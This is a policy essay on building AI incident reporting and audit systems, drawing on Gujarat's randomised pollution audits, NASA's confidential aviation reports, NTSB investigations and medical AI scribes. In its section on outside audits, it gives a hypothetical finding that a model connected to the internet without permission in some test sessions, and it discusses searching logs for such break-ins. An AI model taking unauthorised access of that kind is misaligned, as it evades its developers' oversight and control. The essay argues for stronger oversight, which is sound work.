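Since 1996, Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Under the original system, each factory hired and paid an audit firm, which visited three times a year to measure pollutants and then reported to the state regulator. Auditors could lose their certificates for false reports, and a firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

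These rules did not make the audits reliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but doing the work properly at a textile factory cost about 40,000. Auditors were presumably skipping some measurements and making up the results.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose 233 factories for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

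- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

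Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some factories under the old system, where the auditors did not expect it. The auditors had reported that 7% of dust readings from these factories' boiler chimneys were above the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% were.

Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The reform cut false compliance by 80%. If each reading above the limit counts as a failure, the published estimates also give a rough capture rate:

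| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings above the limit, according to the colleges | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings above the limit, according to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Capture rate | 35% | 86% |

This calculation assumes that every violation the auditors reported was real.

Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance under the new one, so the new system did not just attract more honest auditors. In the earlier experiments, the agents who valued a fictional company stayed biased even though they earned money for accuracy. Gujarat's auditors probably improved more than these agents did because many of the auditors had known that their readings were false.

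About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at the factories. Emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. (A standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary.) Most of the improvement was in wastewater, at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The comparison group also had a few extremely high readings, and when the researchers capped the highest readings, the estimated fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

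The researchers tested the four parts as a package, so they can't tell how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Factories will avoid honest auditors if they can choose, and may bribe assigned ones unless someone checks the readings. Auditors reported noticeably higher pollution as soon as accuracy pay began, which is some evidence that it helped, but the researchers did not randomize that change separately. A government that copied only the random assignment might get a much smaller improvement.

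Gujarat's regulator made random assignment part of its rules in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. J-PAL is the research network the four researchers belong to. 3ie, which helped fund the study, says the new rules cite the study's findings. Someone would have to repeat the measurements to learn whether audits are still accurate under the permanent scheme.

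A health regulator could try the same design on AI scribes. Vendors would pay into a fund, and the regulator would assign each vendor an auditor to compare 500 notes with recordings of the visits. A second reviewer would recheck 100 of them. Rechecking would be easier than in Gujarat because stored notes don't change from day to day as a factory's emissions do. But judging accuracy would be harder than checking whether a dust reading is above the limit, since two honest reviewers may disagree about whether "start aspirin" misrepresents "you could try aspirin". The regulator would need to know how often independent reviewers disagree before it cut an auditor's pay for inaccuracy.

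### Confidential reports to NASA

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop in Virginia on its way to Dulles Airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic control clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. They reported it through United's internal program, and United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

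The FAA wanted a national reporting scheme but realized that people in aviation would not trust one run by the agency that could punish them, according to NASA's *ASRS*. So it asked NASA, which does aviation research but does not regulate airlines, to run it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

Suppose a pilot confuses two flight numbers and climbs to the wrong altitude. The pilot sends NASA a report, and two analysts read it within five working days and may phone the pilot with questions. NASA then removes anything that could identify the pilot, returns the part of the form with the pilot's name as proof of filing, and destroys the original.

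The FAA may still learn of the mistake in another way and record a violation. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA will not fine the pilot or suspend their license if the pilot filed the report within 10 days, the violation was unintentional, and the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence.

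These terms change the incentives that gave the Argentine loan officers a reason to stay silent. A pilot who reports confidentially risks almost nothing, while one who stays silent could lose their license if the FAA finds out. Reporting is therefore the better choice even when exposure is unlikely.

ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally gets more than 10,000, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). It has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 safety alerts. In February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots filed 4,695 reports and air traffic controllers filed 266. But NASA warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of events, so these figures don't show whether pilots make more mistakes than controllers.

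NASA also has no authority to fix the problems it hears about and can only alert the airport, manufacturer or agency responsible. Its staff cannot study every report in depth. An older InvestigateWest article reported that they fully processed only 20% of reports and that the scheme's funding had not risen since 1997. The FAA provides most of the money, so the regulator could weaken the scheme by cutting its funding, even if pilots' names stay confidential.

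NASA runs a similar scheme for railroads, but only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies had joined by 2022, according to a figure Wei and Heim cite. A neutral recipient for reports is therefore not enough to secure participation. Unions and other aviation groups helped design ASRS, and pilots can use it without their airline's approval, whereas the railroad scheme requires the company to take part.

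Wei and Heim doubt that ASRS would transfer easily to AI. Developers compete fiercely and share little about their models, and few of their employees belong to unions. AI engineers also have no license that a regulator could take away, so the FAA's offer to pilots would mean little to them. They would need protection from dismissal and from lawsuits for breaking confidentiality agreements.

Bills in Congress have proposed voluntary AI reporting to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does not regulate developers. But part of its mission is to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness, so engineers might trust its neutrality less than pilots trust NASA's.

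### Investigators who collect their own evidence

People can report only what they notice. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. Seventeen seconds earlier, a controller had told the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet. The crew missed most of the instruction because one of them pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds while the controller spoke.

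The controller could not have known this, and the crew did not survive to report it. NTSB investigators found it on the helicopter's cockpit recorder, as the agency's chairwoman told Congress (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*).

The investigators also analyzed flight-tracking data, which do not depend on anyone filing a report. Between January 2018 and February 2025, planes and helicopters on two routes near the airport came within 1,000 feet of each other 4,067 times, and within 500 feet 348 times. The FAA supplied these data but could not show that it had done the yearly helicopter route reviews its own rules required. The NTSB named the failure to review routes and available data as part of the probable cause.

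The FAA both runs air traffic control and regulates air safety. Jana Price, a safety specialist at the NTSB, told a hearing that air traffic staff feared retaliation and that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad", according to Washington Examiner's *NTSB* (2026). Thousands of close encounters had still reached the FAA's databases, but the agency mostly examined them one at a time to see whether anyone had broken a rule, and it missed the pattern. It also failed to act on warnings from local controllers and helicopter operators, according to NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*.

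The NTSB was originally part of the Department of Transportation. Congress made it fully independent in 1974 because an accident might reveal faults in the department's own work, according to NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*. The board can recommend changes but can't order them. It has issued over 15,500 recommendations and closed more than 12,700. By its own count, recipients carried out 82% of the closed ones, which is about two-thirds of all it has issued, though some are still open.

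Even an independent investigator can depend on the organization it is investigating. The FAA told the NTSB that some of the board's requests for data were "out of scope" and declined at least one. The board also relies on companies' specialists during investigations. *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)*, an older Congressional Research Service report, mentions experts who wanted the board to use government laboratories and universities instead, to reduce the risk of bias.

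Someone investigating an AI failure would need the equivalent of a cockpit recorder. If an AI scribe makes up a prescription and the patient takes the drug, the investigator needs the recording of the visit, the draft, the signed note, and the version and settings of the software. These records may be missing or spread among several companies. The vendor may have changed the underlying model without the hospital's knowledge, and may not know what happened to the patient. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarizes a December 2025 discussion among 36 experts, reports that investigators often can't find out which AI system was involved and that confidentiality clauses stop companies from seeing each other's data.

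A law could require both to keep these records for a fixed period and hand them over after serious harm. Most failures would still need other methods, because fully investigating every wrong note would cost far too much.

### Agencies that promote what they regulate

The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress abolished it in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and a separate agency took over research and development. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the government split the Minerals Management Service into three offices: one to lease the seabed to oil companies, one to collect their payments and one to police their safety.

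There is little evidence that either split improved reporting. Like the laws on safety officers, each split affected a whole industry at once, so there is no comparison group. After 2010, new drilling rules and public attention could also have changed how much companies reported.

Even after a regulator stops promoting an industry, warnings can fail to reach the people who need them. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling water. The new commission, which did not have the job of promoting nuclear power, knew about the event, but no adequate warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They made a similar mistake in March 1979, and part of the reactor core melted. United's warning had also failed to reach TWA's pilots, but in that case the regulator still had the job of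 promoting the industry.

Wei and Heim note that a regulator may also protect its own reputation by not asking for reports that could make it look ineffective. The offshore safety regulator later had the Bureau of Transportation Statistics collect confidential reports of near misses, much as the FAA had done with NASA.

At VA, a similar split would mean that the officer who promotes AI no longer decides which AI uses are high-impact. This would remove an obvious conflict of interest, but we can't infer from the nuclear and offshore cases how many more errors staff would report.

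### Monitoring without the promoter's help

An outside body can also search health records for failures without waiting for the promoter to report them. Suppose an AI system that recommends drug doses raises the rate of a complication from 1.0% to 1.2%. No doctor would notice, but researchers could compare patients at hospitals that use the system with patients elsewhere. They would need about 43,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to account for other differences between the hospitals and identify which patients the system had affected, which they could not do from VA's unlabeled notes.

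Records can also help find individual errors. A program could compare the drugs in a scribe's notes with the prescriptions that doctors issued. If a note describes a prescription that doesn't exist, someone should listen to the recording. The comparison would miss errors about drugs that need no prescription, such as aspirin.

Surveys can reveal problems that people would not report unprompted, as happened when the doctors at Davis were asked about each note. An outside body should choose the notes and write the questions, because a vendor could survey only its most enthusiastic users.

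People harmed by an AI system can report it to a regulator, but they often complain to the company instead. In a European poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. A "report a problem" button could send a copy of each complaint to the regulator. The public also needs a single place to report, like the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which receives reports of oil spills and railroad accidents and passes them to the right agency.

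Even a few extra sources can fill gaps in reporting. Air traffic staff file 7% of the FAA's reports of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, and add details to another 7% filed by others. Drivers likewise supplied most of the reports of traffic violations by Tesla's driving software.

Direct reports work less well when victims don't know that AI was involved. Regulators also need enough staff to separate dangerous failures from ordinary product complaints.

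### Learning from failures and compensating victims

Wei and Heim's framework covers seven choices in designing a reporting system: its goal, who sends and receives reports, what kinds of incident it covers, whether it includes near misses, whether reporting is mandatory, who knows the reporter's identity, and what happens afterward. They found that few systems try both to help people learn from failures and to hold companies responsible for them, because the two goals often require opposite choices. An AI scribe might therefore need two systems:

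| | For learning | For accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Doctors, engineers and patients | The vendor and the hospital |
| Who receives reports | A body that can't punish anyone | A regulator |
| What they cover | Near misses and flaws as well as harm | Deaths and serious injuries |
| Is reporting mandatory? | No | Yes |
| Who is named | Nobody outside the receiving body | The company and the product |
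| What follows | Warnings to every hospital and vendor | Investigation and possible penalties |

Accountability can also make people safer. According to a study that Wei and Heim cite, laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%. Companies may have taken more care because they knew they would have to report breaches.

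In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued guidance that favors the learning approach. They encourage hospitals to send "blinded" reports of AI safety events, with identifying details removed, to an independent body such as a patient safety organization. Removing those details could reassure a hospital that worries about its reputation. But the reports are voluntary, so a hospital whose digital office wants the scribe to succeed could still send nothing.

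The body that receives blinded reports also needs to know the product and version. If ten hospitals each report one case of an AI scribe recording a nonexistent drug but leave out the product's name, nobody can tell whether the errors came from one product or several.

Doctors may report more incidents if lawyers can't use the reports against them. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if they had this protection. People don't always do what they say in a survey, but the FAA's experience with pilots makes it plausible that protection would increase reporting.

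Keeping confidential safety reports out of court can hurt victims. Suppose a patient bleeds after taking aspirin that an AI scribe recommended, and the doctor tells a confidential reporting system that she signed the note without reading it. The patient may never learn this if nobody can use the report in court. But if the patient's lawyer could use it, the doctor might never write it, and other hospitals would not hear about the danger.

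A reasonable compromise is to protect the report but not the evidence that existed before it. The patient could then obtain the recording, the draft, the signed note and the log showing that the doctor had the note open for three seconds. A 2005 federal law takes roughly this approach. It keeps most of what hospitals prepare for patient safety organizations out of lawsuits, but it does not protect the patient's medical record. Legislators should also stop a company from hiding an old email about a known fault by attaching it to a confidential report.

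Companies can keep failures secret even after a lawsuit. Wei and Heim describe manufacturers that used confidential settlements and court orders to keep product defects from the public. A law could let the victim and the company keep the settlement amount private but require them to tell the regulator about the defect.

### Outside audits of AI developers

Some governments are starting to require outside audits of AI developers, as Illinois will from 2028. The experts in The Future Society's discussion supported periodic outside checks after a model's release, though their recommendations were not a consensus. If developers choose and pay their auditors, these audits could have the same weakness as Gujarat's old system. A regulator could instead assign the auditors, pay them from a common fund and have another team repeat part of their work.

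Even an unpaid evaluator can depend on the developer. A group that studies unreleased models needs the developer's permission, and may worry that a harsh report will end its access. METR criticized Anthropic's risk report after seeing the company's internal data, so this pressure does not always silence an evaluator. But Anthropic controlled what METR could see and publish. If the law gave evaluators access, a developer couldn't exclude them for an unwelcome finding.

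Developers have good reasons to keep some information private. Logs contain customers' conversations, and a description of a security flaw could help attackers. An auditor can work with this material in a secure room at the company and publish only the results. For example, the auditor might report that the model connected to the internet without permission in 12 of 2,000 test sessions, but not reveal how the model works. If the developer wants to redact more than this, the regulator should see the full version and decide whether to allow the redactions.

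Random samples can miss rare failures. If an auditor finds no break-ins among 2,000 randomly chosen test sessions, there could still be up to about 1,500 per million sessions, so the auditor also needs to search the full logs. A developer may have deleted logs or never kept them, so the auditor should compare the number of logged sessions with another record, such as the company's bills for computing power.

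Finding suitable people may be harder than finding the money. The engineering colleges that checked Gujarat's auditors did not compete with them for the factories' business, but many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or hope to be hired by one. The regulator could bar auditors from joining a company soon after examining it, but it would then have fewer candidates.

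The regulator also needs the power and expertise to act on what auditors find. In the year before the Gujarat experiment, authorities cut off utilities to about one in ten of the factories at least once, so factories had reason to fear an accurate report. An AI developer that faces no such consequences could receive an accurate audit and leave its model unchanged.
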